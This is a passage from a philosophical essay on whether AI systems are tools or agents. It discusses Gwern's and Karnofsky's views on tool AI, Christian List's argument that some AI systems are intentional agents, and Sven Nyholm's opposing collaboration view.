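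The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents even if tools are safer. For example, if human approval takes half the time needed for each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can only double the speed of trading. Gwern thinks agents will also learn better, because they can seek out the data they need. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then became better than any of them by playing against itself.

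A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described the same pressure in everyday work. The administrator would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern points out that Google Maps can create new traffic jams because so many drivers follow its directions. This is a good reason not to assume that displaying a plan is harmless, but it doesn't show that Google Maps has a goal. Gwern also says the danger that a tool would develop an agent's plans seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at imitating agents by predicting text. Like the network that copied DQN, such a model can behave as an agent would without the history that Butlin requires.

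Karnofsky later became less confident in his proposal. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that with reinforcement learning, it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He also thought the new methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results, but he did not conclude that the tool approach had no potential.

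Many current assistants can work as tools or as agents. An assistant asked for a travel plan can write one, and if it has access to a booking site, the same model may be able to buy the tickets. Companies can still keep a model from acting by withholding that access, as Karnofsky hoped. But they can't give users the readable calculation he imagined, because a language model doesn't normally produce its advice by scoring a list of options that users could inspect. The model's own explanation may also be wrong, as when Anthropic's model incorrectly wrote that it had added two numbers by carrying the one.

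### Intentional agents or instruments

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, defends the view that some AI systems are agents in a fuller sense. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he argues that something has free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives, and acts because of its own beliefs and goals. The first condition is the most relevant to the tool argument, because an intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

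Like Dennett, List asks whether people can explain a system well by treating it as an agent. But he regards a good explanation as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. Physicists have similar grounds for believing in gravity, since it explains how things move.

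Some critics say that it may be useful to talk as if AI systems had goals, but that they are really only mechanisms. In reply, List argues that people are physical systems too. If a committee member raises her hand to vote yes, her intention explains this better than the exact state of her brain does. She would have raised her hand even if a few neurons had fired differently, but not if she had intended to abstain. By the same reasoning, if an AI system's behaviour varies systematically with its representations and goals, these can be causes of that behaviour.

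List thinks that a deterministic program can also have alternatives. The same beliefs and goals are compatible with many detailed states of the machine, and these may lead to different choices. So a description in terms of beliefs and goals can leave the choice open even if the state of the circuits determines it.

He concludes that we have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though he does not try to settle whether any current system has free will. He distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks requires a capacity for moral thought that other animals largely lack. A machine could therefore be an agent without deserving blame for anything.

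List does not extend this conclusion to thermostats or chess computers. He says we could describe a chess computer equally well as a rule that assigns a next move to every position, without mentioning goals or choices. This seems too quick, because a human opponent can't use that rule to predict the computer's moves and still has to rely on the intentional stance. A language model's weights also define a rule, which assigns probabilities to the next word of any text. List would reply that explanations without goals become impractical for systems that are complex enough. That may be true, but then a chess computer differs from a language model only in degree. Butlin can exclude a hand-written chess program more simply, because it has not learned to play.

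Sven Nyholm defended the opposing view in 2018, in a passage that List quotes. He argued that people should regard AI systems as collaborating with the humans who initiate, supervise and manage what the systems do, rather than as acting on their own. For example, a self-driving car doesn't drive anywhere until someone gives it a destination.

List answers that a system can be an agent while it is active, even if it is inactive between tasks, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. His reply is convincing. A sheepdog is a similar example, since a shepherd initiates, supervises and manages its work without supplying all of its goals.

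One could better defend Nyholm's view by asking what is at stake for the machine. A sheepdog gets hungry whatever the shepherd wants, and would look for food if the shepherd disappeared. A language model has no such needs, and it may pursue opposite goals for different users. One could therefore say that the goals are really the users' and that the model is only their instrument. Noë's contrast between computers and amoebas suggests a similar argument.

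This is a good reason to doubt that anything matters to a language model, and it fits the courts' practice of holding people and companies responsible for what their software does. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model has beliefs. A ship's lookout may not care where the ship is going, and may work for a different captain every month, but he still believes there are rocks ahead when he reports them. He also wants to stay alive, as a language model presumably does not, but showing that he needs this desire to have the belief would take a further argument.
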